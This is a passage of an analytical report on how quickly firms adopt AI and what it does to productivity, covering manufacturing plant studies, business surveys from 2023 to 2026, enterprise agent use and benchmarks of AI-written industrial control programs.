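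Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US total factor productivity (output relative to all measured inputs) at the end of 2017 would be 15.9 percent higher if the missing investment related to computer hardware and software were counted. The estimate covers computing in general, so it doesn't show that AI follows the same curve.

### How much productivity fell

McElheran and colleagues combined the answers about tasks and technologies into an index of AI use. When they accounted for size, industry, management, equipment and other differences between plants, total factor productivity was 1.33 percent lower for each standard deviation of AI use, or about $266,000 a year for a plant with annual value added of $20 million. Before those adjustments, a plant one standard deviation higher on the index had about 10 percent more value added than other plants with similar analytics software. That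 advantage disappeared when they compared plants of similar size in the same industry.

A second dataset follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. McElheran and colleagues assumed that practically none of them used AI in 2012 and compared each firm with its own past, which removes the effect of lasting differences between firms. Productivity fell by about 1.9 percent for each standard deviation of AI use, relative to firms that used less AI.

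Both results could still make AI look better than it was, because the firms with the most to gain probably adopted it first. McElheran and colleagues therefore also used an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes how much AI a plant uses but should not affect its productivity in any other way. They chose whether the manager had named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants where the manager had not named it scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their labour productivity was about 6 percent lower. If the extra AI caused the whole difference, a full standard deviation of AI would have about 12 times that effect:

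−0.064 ÷ 0.083 = −0.77

The numbers are in logarithms, so −0.77 corresponds to a loss of 54 percent. The same method gives −0.587 for total factor productivity, or a loss of 44 percent.

The 44 percent applies only to plants that would use AI intensively if a lack of expertise didn't stand in the way, but not otherwise, which make up about 3 percent of the sample. It leaves out plants that would have adopted AI anyway, which probably gained the most from it. Compared with the average plant, the plants it covers were more likely to belong to a company with several plants and to spend heavily on cloud computing. But they were 60 percent less likely to be highly digitized and 48 percent less likely to share a site with headquarters, so they had less data for the AI to learn from and perhaps less support from senior managers.

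In an earlier version, from April 2025, McElheran and colleagues put the loss at around 60 percentage points, a figure repeated in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. The estimate may not have changed, since −0.587 is about 60 percent if read directly as a percentage but 44 percent when converted correctly.

Either way, the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 65 percent for the loss. The estimate is also correct only if AI caused the whole productivity gap between the two groups of plants. If each manager gave one main answer, those who named expertise had presumably found a use for AI that they could afford, and their plants may have been more productive for other reasons. If half of the gap had another cause, the loss would be 25 percent.

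McElheran and colleagues checked for this in two groups of plants where the manager's answer made no significant difference to AI use: single-plant firms and job shops, which make small batches to order. They found no significant productivity gap in either group, which is somewhat reassuring, but the margins of error are wide enough to include a gap of 6 percent.

All three methods point to an early loss, so the evidence that a loss occurred is stronger than the evidence for its size. For a typical plant, a loss of 1 to 2 percent per standard deviation is more believable than 44 percent, although McElheran and colleagues think errors in measuring AI use make the smaller estimates too low.

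### Signs of real disruption

McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to real disruption. They give the example of an algorithm that learns the best machine settings by trying different ones during production, so each poor choice reduces output. A plant might also run its old production line alongside the new one until managers trust the AI.

If this happened often, half-finished goods should have piled up between the stages of production. In the instrumental-variable estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use raised the build-up of these goods by $2.9 million, compared with an average build-up of about $0.4 million. It also raised the number of robots by about half and cut employment by about 43 percent. These estimates are as uncertain as the 44 percent figure because they come from the same method. But they suggest that plants were physically rearranging production,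 which usually causes some real losses. Plants may also do useful work during this process that their accounts don't record, so mismeasurement could still explain part of the dip.

Some of the benefit may have gone to other plants in the same company. McElheran and colleagues estimate that labour productivity was 40 percent higher at plants without AI if their company used it elsewhere. This estimate comes from a similar method and is probably also too high. If the effect is real, a plant manager could bear the cost of adopting AI while other plants got the benefit, much as in a company that pilots a system at one plant and asks the others to pay for their own.

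### Why old plants did worse

In the plant data, the loss was concentrated in plants at least 25 years old. The instrumental-variable estimate for them is a 68 percent fall in total factor productivity, while younger plants had no significant loss. The pattern is more moderate in the firm data. The next table uses the published equations to calculate the effect of one standard deviation more AI on firms of different ages.

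| Age of firm (years) | Change in productivity, 2012–2017 (percent) | Extra growth in labour productivity, 2017–2021 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +3.0 | +1.1 |
| 10 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 25 | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| 40 | −3.4 | +0.1 |

By these estimates, AI helped firms under about 13 years old from the beginning and hurt older ones. The average firm in the data was about 25 years old. Firms that emphasized new products and markets more had smaller early losses, perhaps because they could spread the cost of AI over growing sales.

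Old machines may be one cause, but McElheran and colleagues have direct evidence for another. Old plants that adopted AI gave up management practices that had previously worked. Workers on the factory floor reviewed performance figures less often, and fewer of them knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues cite an American car plant where workers wrote problems on whiteboards so that managers could pass the solutions on to others in similar jobs. A plant that replaces some of these workers with AI can lose both their knowledge and the routines that spread it.

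McElheran and colleagues calculate that these abandoned practices explain about half of the old plants' loss. They multiply the decline in management practices at old plants by the effect of such practices on productivity in earlier research, which gives a loss of 32 percent out of the total of 68. But as with McKinsey's forecast error, the share depends on which cause is counted first. If the other causes are counted first, management explains only about 23 percent of the loss. In logarithms, where the order doesn't matter, it explains 35 percent, close to the "one-third" in the April 2025 version. Old plants' trouble with AI was therefore partly organizational, but most of it may have had other causes.

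### How strong the recovery was

Firms that already used AI in 2017 did better over the next four years. For each additional standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by 0.8 percent more, revenue by 0.5 percent more and labour productivity by 0.3 percent more. McElheran and colleagues interpret this as the rising part of the J-curve.

The rise is small compared with the dip. If labour productivity grew 0.3 percent every four years, a firm would need more than 20 years to make up a 1.9 percent loss. The comparison is rough because the loss was in total factor productivity rather than labour productivity, and because growth may speed up later. So far the data show only the start of a recovery, which could still stop short of a net gain.

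The growth figures may also be too favourable, because they include only firms that survived until 2021. Suppose 100 firms of equal size adopt AI, 90 of them grow by 2 percent and 10 close. The survivors' average growth is 2 percent, but the group has shrunk by about 8 percent. Firms without AI close too, so the size of the bias depends on whether failed AI projects made closure more likely, which the published results don't show. Growing firms may also simply have been more interested in AI.

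McElheran and colleagues also can't tell how long the dip lasts, because they don't know when each firm adopted AI. A firm that used it in 2017 might have started four years or four months earlier. Their performance data end in 2022, the year generative AI tools became widely available. The plants used older kinds of AI, such as machine vision and forecasting software, and newer systems may be easier or harder to fit into production.

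### When managers saw no use for AI

Chui and colleagues thought that customers already saw "real value" in industrial IoT, but many plant managers did not see it in AI. The 28.4 percent who cited the lack of a use for AI could make up as much as 37 percent of the plants without it.

Surveys of the whole economy had similar results. CEPR's *New technologies automation and productivity across US firms* describes a Census Bureau survey of more than 300,000 firms, only 3.2 percent of which used AI between 2016 and 2018. Among firms that didn't, 49 percent said AI was not applicable to their business, while only 7 percent said it was too expensive. Another 41 percent reported no obstacle. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) also found that inapplicability was the most common reason for not using AI.

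Some of these managers were probably right. A job shop may never make enough copies of one part to train a machine vision system to recognize defects. A plant with good statistical forecasts may have little to gain from AI. If its existing software avoids $90,000 of a possible $100,000 in yearly losses from excess stock, AI that avoids $96,000 saves only $6,000 more a year.

Low value may also explain some of the answers about cost. A company could describe a system that costs $200,000 and saves $20,000 a year as either too expensive or having no business use.

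But a manager can fail to see a use that exists. McElheran and colleagues sometimes call this obstacle "difficulty of identifying business use cases", which could mean that the plant had no use for AI or that nobody there knew how to find one. Managers who know little about AI may not realise that their obstacle is a lack of expertise.

The productivity results partly support the sceptical managers. Plants that could have gone either way on AI and chose to adopt it seem to have lost output in the short run, so a manager in a similar plant who rejected AI in 2021 may well have avoided a loss. That manager may also have missed later growth, but the measured growth was close to zero for old firms.

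If low value was part of the problem, removing the other obstacles would have had a limited effect. Even if training had led every plant that cited expertise as an obstacle to adopt AI, the share using it would have risen from 22.8 percent to at most 35 percent. Cheaper installation and common standards would have helped more plants, but only those with a worthwhile use for AI. A forecast that assumed every factory would eventually adopt AI would have been too high even if installation had been free.

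## Language-model AI in companies, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, just as McElheran and colleagues' factory data end. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and can write, summarize and produce computer code. Whether companies have adopted such models faster than they adopted connected machines depends on which of the four quantities one compares: number of devices, firms with any use, use at scale, or value. For AI, the amount of text the models produce has to stand in for the number of devices.

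### One in four US businesses

A quarter of US businesses now use AI, according to the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey, cited in the Fortune article *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Three years earlier, the rate was 3.8%, according to *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (Breaux and Dinlersoz, 2023).

The rise looks steeper than it was because the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. Under the narrower question, the rate rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organization. Under the broader question, it rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

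The Bureau then changed the wording again to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new name seems to have made little difference so far, since the next two survey results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent.

Businesses slightly underestimated how quickly they would adopt AI. The current rate is 2.3 percentage points above the rate they predicted six months earlier. The German companies that PwC surveyed in 2014 overestimated how quickly they would adopt Industry 4.0, but they were forecasting five years ahead.

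The closest European figure is from Eurostat, which found that 20 percent of EU enterprises with at least ten people used AI in 2025. It also found that 29 percent used IoT devices in 2021, a decade after Industry 4.0 got its name. AI use reached about two-thirds of that level within three years of ChatGPT's release, but some of the firms counted had used older kinds of AI for much longer.

Other counts of AI use are far higher than the Census Bureau's. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Bureau's count with figures from McKinsey and from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. McKinsey's results come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

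| Source | Sample | What counts as use | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, in Lichtenberg | US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25 |
| Ramp, in Benaich | More than 85,000 US businesses in Ramp's payment data | A payment for an AI product during the month | 56 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | Active use by the firm | 69 |
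| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90 |

Most of the difference probably comes from who is in the sample, as with the surveys Allen compared. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organizations with revenue above $1 billion, while most US businesses have only a few employees. Ramp's customers have already chosen to manage their spending with software. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) nevertheless says that "more than half of all businesses" pay for AI, apparently based on Ramp's data.

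The Census sample is the most representative of the four, but firms can ignore the survey, which they could not do with the Bureau's earlier survey of factories. About 90 percent do ignore it, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). Nobody knows whether those firms use AI more or less than the ones that respond.

### Why first use spread quickly

An office worker can start using a language model within minutes. The model runs in the supplier's data centre and the worker reaches it through a browser, so no technician has to fit a sensor or find the manual for an old controller. Several suppliers offer a free version.

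The total cost can be as high as an industrial system's, or higher. If a subscription costs $30 a month, a company that buys one for each of 1,000 employees pays $360,000 a year. The plant with 1,000 motors paid €600,000 once for its monitoring system. But the company can start with one employee for $30 and cancel a month later, whereas the plant had to pay for a gateway, a data platform and a security review before it got its first useful alarm.

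Workers can also start using generative AI without asking anyone. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used it at 23 percent of firms, including some that had not adopted it as a business. The official adoption rate therefore understates use, because a manager who doesn't know about it will answer no when surveyed. Such hidden use was hardly possible with industrial IoT, since a machine operator could not connect a controller to the cloud without the engineers noticing.

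Language models therefore had the same advantage as the robot vacuum cleaners and smart speakers that helped homes beat McKinsey's IoT forecast.

### How much work involves AI

Many workers use AI only occasionally. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of US employees said they used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Even so, adoption has been quick by historical standards. Goldschlag cites official figures showing that the share of employed adults using a computer at work took 13 years, from 1984 to 1997, to rise from about 25 to 50 percent.

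Executives don't use AI much more intensively. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the executives they surveyed used it regularly, but average use was 1.5 hours a week. If AI let an executive do three hours of work in that time, it would save 1.5 hours, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

Use within firms is also narrow. According to Bonney and colleagues, 57 percent of businesses that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau asked about. Two thirds of firms used it only to help people with their tasks, without replacing any tasks or creating new ones.

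The most detailed evidence comes from a supplier. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies buy and manage centrally. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the product's output, measured in tokens (words and parts of words), rose sevenfold. It rose almost fourfold at companies that already had the product in June, so existing customers accounted for about half of the growth and new ones for the rest. By comparison, the number of IoT devices worldwide grew by about 80 percent in five years.

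The token count can also rise without much change in the work, for example if a new version of ChatGPT writes longer answers to the same questions. Output sped up in early 2026 at both old and new customers, which Chatterji and colleagues think reflects something that affected all customers at once. But the count leaves out rival products, personal accounts and software that companies build on OpenAI's models, so it misses some of the most advanced uses. All five researchers work for OpenAI or received payment from it, and they did not disclose the number of customers.

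The records also show that in a typical week, more than half of active users used it to write documentation or other technical text, and nearly half used it for technical computer work. Drafting messages was also common. Workers at the start of their careers sent it eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same company, while executives sent fewer than average. A person can do most of these tasks alone and check the result by reading it, so the company doesn't have to reorganize. Chatterji and colleagues warn against equating rapid adoption with "immediate productivity transformation".

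A larger share of companies report using AI at scale than reported doing so with industrial technology. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 44 percent of respondents said their organizations were scaling AI across the enterprise, according to Fortune (2026). In the World Economic Forum and McKinsey's 2018 survey of industrial companies, 29 percent had begun to roll out new technology across production. But the AI survey covers offices as well as factories, and "scaling" may mean only that every employee has an account.

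Progress is less even for agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps and use other software. The share of organizations scaling agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year among those with revenue above $1 billion, but stayed at 22 percent among smaller ones.

### Office work at manufacturers

Manufacturing is one of the sectors where Bonney and colleagues found AI use lagging. In Allen's comparison of surveys, manufacturing's measured rate more than doubled, rising by 7.5 points, when the Census question was broadened. The rate must therefore have been below 7.5 percent under the old question and below 15 percent under the new one. Among all businesses it was then about 18 percent. According to Goldschlag, manufacturers expected their rate to rise 5 to 6 points within six months, which would have brought it to 21 percent at most by the middle of 2026.

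In 2021, by contrast, almost 23 percent of plants reported some use of AI. The difference probably reflects how the surveys were designed rather than factories abandoning AI. The earlier survey listed particular tasks and technologies and left out many small firms, whereas the current one asks a single general question about the past two weeks. A manager whose inspection camera has used machine vision for years may not think of it as AI unless the survey mentions machine vision.

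Even a manufacturer counted as an AI user may have no AI on the factory floor. Among adopters in all industries, 52 percent used AI in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in IT. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses. The current figures therefore overstate AI use in production, much as door cameras inflated Eurostat's count of IoT users.

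Using OpenAI data, Chatterji and colleagues also found that US listed companies with more buildings and machinery per employee were slightly less likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise than companies of similar size in the same broad industry. The difference almost disappeared when they compared companies within narrower industries. This suggests that some kinds of production have less use for a chatbot, and that a company's heavy investment in machines is not itself the obstacle.

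### Twelve companies and their software agents

Software development should be one of the easiest core processes to hand over to AI. The work is already digital, nobody has to retrofit a machine, and programmers can test code by running it. For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about how far their companies had adopted AI in software development. The next table shows the most advanced level at which each company used AI in its normal development work.

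| Level | What the AI does | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Employees use their own tools, which the company doesn't provide | 0 |
| 1 | Assistants provided by the company help with code, debugging and documentation | 7 |
| 2 | Agents handle particular tasks with clear limits, such as reviewing code | 4 |
| 3 | Several agents divide up a larger job under human direction | 1 |
| 4 | Agents write complete software from a general description | 0 |
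| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and rewrite software on their own | 0 |

Four of the 12 companies had experimental systems that went beyond what they used routinely. At one, in a safety-regulated industry, a group of agents broke down possible malfunctions into scenarios, rated the severity of each and drew up a table of requirements. A person checked only the final result. The company could not use this system for safety work because it would have needed to document the limits of the system's behaviour, and a language model can respond differently to the same input.

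This unpredictability was one of four barriers that came up repeatedly. Tests can show that code runs without certain errors, but they can't fully establish that it does what the customer and the regulations require. A person still has to read the code, and generating it faster doesn't speed up that review. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 lines of code a day and a careful reviewer checks 400 lines an hour. The company then needs 25 hours of review a day, or about three full-time reviewers. One regulated company in the study required two people to review code, which would double that. Two participants said that for complex or unusual tasks it was quicker to write the code themselves.

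Another barrier was that the knowledge an agent needs may be scattered across code, design documents, requirements and regulations. Different departments may store these separately, and together they may exceed what a model can process at once. Models also performed poorly on proprietary content, such as a company's own programming language, because their training data contained little of it. Engineers who connect old machines face a similar problem when the only manual explaining what a data register contains has been lost.

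The last barrier, confidentiality, makes the others worse. A company that can't send its data to an outside supplier has to run a smaller model on its own computers, and participants found these models less capable. One company with its own programming languages and hardware did this, and its code-review agents reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours. But the agents relied on a searchable database of internal documents, which took substantial work to keep up to date as the code changed. The company had not extended the agents to the whole development process.

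Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found participants through professional networks, which favoured people who knew about AI, so the average company is probably less advanced than those in the study. The study also relied on participants' accounts, and one employee may not know everything a large company is doing. The study is still useful evidence of why a company can have a working agent and not use it, even in a field with few physical obstacles.

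### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives a much more pessimistic figure. People often quote it as showing that 95 percent of generative AI pilots fail. According to *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026), the claim is that 95 percent of pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss, and the evidence is 150 interviews, about 350 survey responses and 300 deployments.

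The MIT report found that 60 percent of organizations had evaluated AI systems built for a particular business task, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had put one into production. A quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot therefore reached production. The other 95 percent of organizations include many that never ran a pilot, just as the 70 percent of manufacturers in "pilot purgatory" included companies that had not begun. The report also found that nearly 40 percent of organizations had deployed general tools such as ChatGPT.

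A pilot can also succeed without a measurable effect on profit. Suppose a company with a yearly profit of $500 million gives an AI tool to 20 employees who each cost $100,000 a year, and the tool saves them a tenth of their time. The saving is worth $200,000 a year, or 0.04 percent of profit, which is too small to detect in the company's results. To judge the pilot, the company would have to measure how long those employees took to do the same work before and after they got the tool.

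Costa uses the 95 percent figure to argue that companies' difficulties in deploying AI, rather than the quality of the models, hold back returns. He describes six stages from choosing a model to earning a profit. If 61 percent of projects passed each stage, for example, only 5 percent would pass all six. But Costa calls his rates illustrative, and many other combinations would also give 5 percent, so the calculation doesn't confirm the MIT figure. He works for HCLTech, which helps other companies deploy AI, so he has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, as McKinsey did in pilot purgatory.

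### Productivity without profit

McKinsey's survey also gives a much higher estimate of success. In 2026, 37 percent of respondents attributed some positive effect on operating profit to AI. Fortune calls this effect "meaningful", but by Benaich's account any positive effect counted. Fortune also describes the result as unchanged from 2025, when the figure was 39 percent (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). That description is fair, because with fewer than 2,000 respondents in each year, a two-point drop could easily be chance.

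It stayed flat while use grew quickly and 80 percent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. People may overestimate how much time they save, but some of the gains are real. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, cite a field experiment in which access to generative AI made customer-support agents 15 percent more productive on average. They argue that organizations can lose such gains, for instance when the people who set AI policy are far removed from those who do the work.

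Suppose 1,000 employees each cost $100,000 a year and each save an hour a week, or 2.5 percent of their time, by using a language model. The saved time is worth $2.5 million a year, and the subscriptions cost $360,000. The company can turn much of that time into profit by handling more orders with the same staff or leaving some vacancies unfilled. If employees instead use the time to write longer reports or go home earlier, profit falls by the cost of the subscriptions.

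Few companies seem to have cut jobs because of AI. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 95.7 percent of businesses in a Census supplement covering November 2025 to February 2026 said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months. The rest were almost evenly split between increases and decreases. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32 percent of respondents had expected AI to reduce head count within a year, but only 14 percent reported a reduction. These respondents mostly work for larger organizations than the typical US business. Companies thus greatly overestimated AI's effect on their workforce, though they started using it slightly sooner than they had expected.

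Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity over three years. Companies may be in the early part of a J-curve, still doing the unmeasured work of reorganizing, or writing and summarizing may never have been a large enough part of their costs to matter. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

The same executives expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. That is less than half a percentage point a year, below the low end of GE's forecast for the industrial internet. Most of these executives presumably have no AI platform to sell, so they have less incentive than GE had to overstate the gains.

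## Causes of delay that capable AI could reduce

Companies had to install industrial IoT, connect it to old systems and make sense of its data before it saved them anything. Capable AI, meaning AI that can do most of a skilled professional's computer-based work with little supervision, could do much of this itself. Unlike a vibration sensor, a language model can look up a register in a controller's manual. It could also configure the gateway, write the work order and chase the supplier for a bearing. If AI can remove obstacles to its own adoption, the slow spread of industrial IoT may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will be adopted.

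### The drop-in remote worker

The best-known version of this argument is in *Situational Awareness* by Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher. He compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to a clever new employee five minutes into the job, who hasn't read the company's documents or met the team but would be quite useful a month later. He thought the remaining problems were getting a model to pick up background knowledge as a new employee does, work on one project for weeks instead of minutes, and use a computer the way a person does. He expected that solving them would produce, by 2027, a "drop-in remote worker" that joins the company's calls, reads its files and completes large projects alone.

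Aschenbrenner accepted that earlier models would need a lot of tedious work, or "schlep", because companies have to change workflows and build infrastructure around them. A drop-in AI worker would need much less of it, so it might arrive before companies had finished integrating the earlier models, and the economic value of AI would then jump.

Suppose a company starts a four-year project in 2024 to build AI into its order processing. In 2027 an AI drop-in worker appears that can learn the job in three months. The company gets its savings a year early but writes off most of what it spent on the project. It would have done better to wait, so companies that expect drop-in workers have a reason to adopt today's AI slowly.

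The industrial record therefore still applies to the earlier models. Aschenbrenner also limited his claim to jobs that people can do remotely, which excludes electricians who install sensors, and he thought robotics might take longer.

Developers have made progress on his list. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model can install and test software and troubleshoot problems it sees on a screen. By the company's figures, it scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Picking up background knowledge has proved harder.

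### Slow diffusion as an excuse

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees that AI as capable as a person would spread quickly, and he concludes that current AI can't be that capable because it hasn't spread quickly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls the usual appeal to slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for missing capability.

Patel borrows one argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants find a place in the economy right away. AI workers should be even easier to take on, because they could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself instead of taking a risk on each new person. Patel adds that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and that AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude below what human-level models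 would earn.

The revenue gap doesn't settle the question, because slow integration would also produce it. The comparison with hiring is a better argument, but industrial IoT is a partial counterexample. Manufacturers could already hire engineers, who have human-level intelligence, yet BMW's engineers needed six years to extend their conveyor monitoring to most of one plant's main assembly lines. Patel could reply that good engineers are scarce and expensive, whereas a company could run a thousand copies of a good AI engineer. That is a fair reply for whatever part of the six years went into computer work, but not for time spent waiting for permission, a budget or a scheduled stop.

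Patel says the missing capability is continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. He called this a "huge bottleneck" in a June 2025 essay. In December he gave the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and while a human assistant learns on the job, nobody would build a training program for every small task in every laboratory.

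Factories have the same problem. After a year on the job, a factory technician knows which noisy motors are fine. Patel thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, and expected AI that could fully replace knowledge workers within a decade or two. He and Aschenbrenner disagree about when AI will reach that point, but neither expects slow adoption after that.

### Writing control programs

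Programmable logic controllers are a good place to test whether AI can reduce delays, because their programs are text and the engineers who write them are expensive. Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) report in *Spec2Control* that programming a mid-sized plant can take a team of ten more than a year. They work for the automation supplier ABB, which is building their system into its products.

In one test, GPT-5 turned written requirements into control diagrams for 65 sections of ten fictional but realistic plants. It chose the right control strategy every time and got 98.6 percent of the main connections and 168 of 173 alarm settings right. At that rate, someone would have to find about 29 wrong settings in a plant with 1,000 alarm settings.

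Koziolek and colleagues estimate that the system saves 94 to 96 percent of the labour, because an engineer takes 86 to 128 minutes to draw a section by hand and about 5 minutes to fix the AI's version. They leave out the time an engineer needs to check that the diagram does what the customer wants, a median of 43 minutes per section, because a diagram drawn by hand needs the same check. With checking included, the total falls from 129–171 minutes to 48, a saving of 63 to 72 percent. Checking takes up nine tenths of the remaining time, so a faster model would barely help, and a large further saving would require a model reliable enough to need less checking.

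The test was also easier than real work because a language model wrote the requirements and people reviewed them beforehand, whereas customers' own documents can be incomplete or contradictory. When the team tried the system on commercial projects, they had to interview experienced engineers about how to combine ABB's standard blocks. A better model would still lack any rules that nobody had written down, although it could conduct the interviews.

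A diagram or program can also look right and behave wrongly. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written programs for 301 small control tasks and compared every output with a correct program's after each controller cycle. Across eight models and several methods, 84 percent of the programs compiled, meaning they were valid code, but only 72 percent behaved correctly. When models wrote the program in a single attempt, they succeeded on 87 percent of tasks whose correct program had at most 20 lines, and on 49 percent of those with more than 80. One faulty program moved a new value through four positions in one cycle, when it should have moved it one position per cycle. A reset two cycles later hid the mistake, so a test that checked only the final output would have missed it.

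Real machines add another difficulty because commands take time to have an effect. A program might close a gripper, wait one second and then raise it. On a day when the gripper takes longer to close, it rises without the part. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested for such errors by connecting AI-written programs to a simulated plant. The table compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-5.5 from 2026.

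| Type of task | What the program has to coordinate | GPT-4o success (percent) | GPT-5.5 success (percent) | GPT-5.5 runs that broke a safety rule (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving devices | One function | 8 | 73 | 2 |
| Moving devices | Several steps of one job | 0 | 76 | 7 |
| Moving devices | Several jobs that share equipment | 0 | 16 | 65 |
| Handling parts | One function | 10 | 98 | 0 |
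| Handling parts | Several steps of one job | 1 | 93 | 2 |
| Handling parts | Several jobs that share equipment | 0 | 28 | 32 |

In about two years, the models went from failing nearly every task to succeeding at most tasks that involve one job. The hardest tasks may well follow, so the 16 and 28 percent figures are a poor basis for a long forecast. The models also had only one attempt and couldn't test their code, as a working agent could.

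Kim and colleagues tried four methods that use AI to check or repair the code, but none was consistently better than asking GPT-5.5 once. One program passed all the checks the AI had written for it and then got stuck. It held on to a part until the receiving device confirmed it had the part, but the device could confirm only after the program let go. The AI had made the same mistake in the checks as in the program. Someone who knows the machine would probably notice the mistake, which is one reason to keep a person in the process.

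*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the robot maker KUKA and its parent company Midea, describes a system that delivers a program only after the current version has passed its checks. Averaged over seven models, the system passed 73 percent of 117 small tasks, where a pass meant meeting at least 80 percent of the requirements. When the new code had to run inside an existing project, its behaviour scored 52 out of 100, compared with 31 for the best rival method. Across several internal projects at KUKA, development time fell by a reported average of 45 percent. KUKA has an interest in a high number because it is putting the system into its own product, but a tool can save time even if it sometimes makes mistakes. If programming takes a fifth of a project, cutting programming time by 45 percent shortens the whole project by 9 percent.

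### Naming signals and translating between standards

In the example plant with 1,000 motors, an engineer needed 833 hours to find, name and check 5,000 signals. Much of this work is reading manuals and matching descriptions, which language models are well suited to.

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a test in which language models converted the documentation of 20 industrial components, such as sensors and controllers, into the Asset Administration Shell, a standard digital description of equipment. People checked the results by hand and found that, for most fields, more than 95 percent of entries were accurate. But a description is fully usable only if every field is right. If each description had five fields, each field were right 95 percent of the time, and errors were independent, about 77 percent of descriptions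 would have no mistakes.

That test started from documents. *Quality Metrics for LLM-Generated Asset Administration Shells* (2026) notes that someone usually has to extract the data by hand for old equipment or another company's equipment, and that few labelled examples exist for testing how well a model extracts it.

Building managers have a similar problem with pumps, fans and thermostats. They can use Brick, a standard vocabulary with 936 classes in its latest version, but someone has to assign each data point to a class. *Brick-DICL* (2026) describes a system in which several models classify each point and flag the doubtful ones for a person to check. Suppose such a system flags 10 percent of the signals in the example plant and names 98 percent of the others correctly. The engineer's work would fall from 833 hours to 83, but 90 signals would have wrong names that nobody had checked.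 That may be acceptable for an energy report but not for a system that stops machines.

Some classification mistakes are hard to catch from a sensor's name alone. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) gives an example in which the name suggests one class, but the manual shows that the sensor sits in the chamber where fresh and returning air mix, which puts it in a different class. A model that can search the manual will get this right, so such errors should become rarer. Nobody has yet measured whether people using this system would then spend less time reviewing.

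Besides what a sensor measures, the software also needs to know which machine the sensor belongs to. *Automated Brick Schema Knowledge Graph Completion Across Buildings* (2026) reports that people still enter these relations by hand for every new building. A model could infer many of them from drawings, if the drawings are up to date.

Some designers of these systems don't trust a model with the final decision. In *CRASM-Gate* (2026), a system for translating between industrial standards such as OPC UA and the Asset Administration Shell, a model may suggest a match, but fixed rules accept or reject it. Rules can catch a temperature matched to a pressure, but not two temperature sensors that someone has swapped.

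### Bad records and missing ones

Cleaning data partly involves working out what the records leave out, and AI should make this take much less labor. A technician may write only "pump OK" in a repair record, but also order a seal on Thursday and message a colleague about a leak. A model with access to all three records could work out that a seal failed on Thursday. It could do the same for thousands of old repairs, which no data scientist would have time to do.

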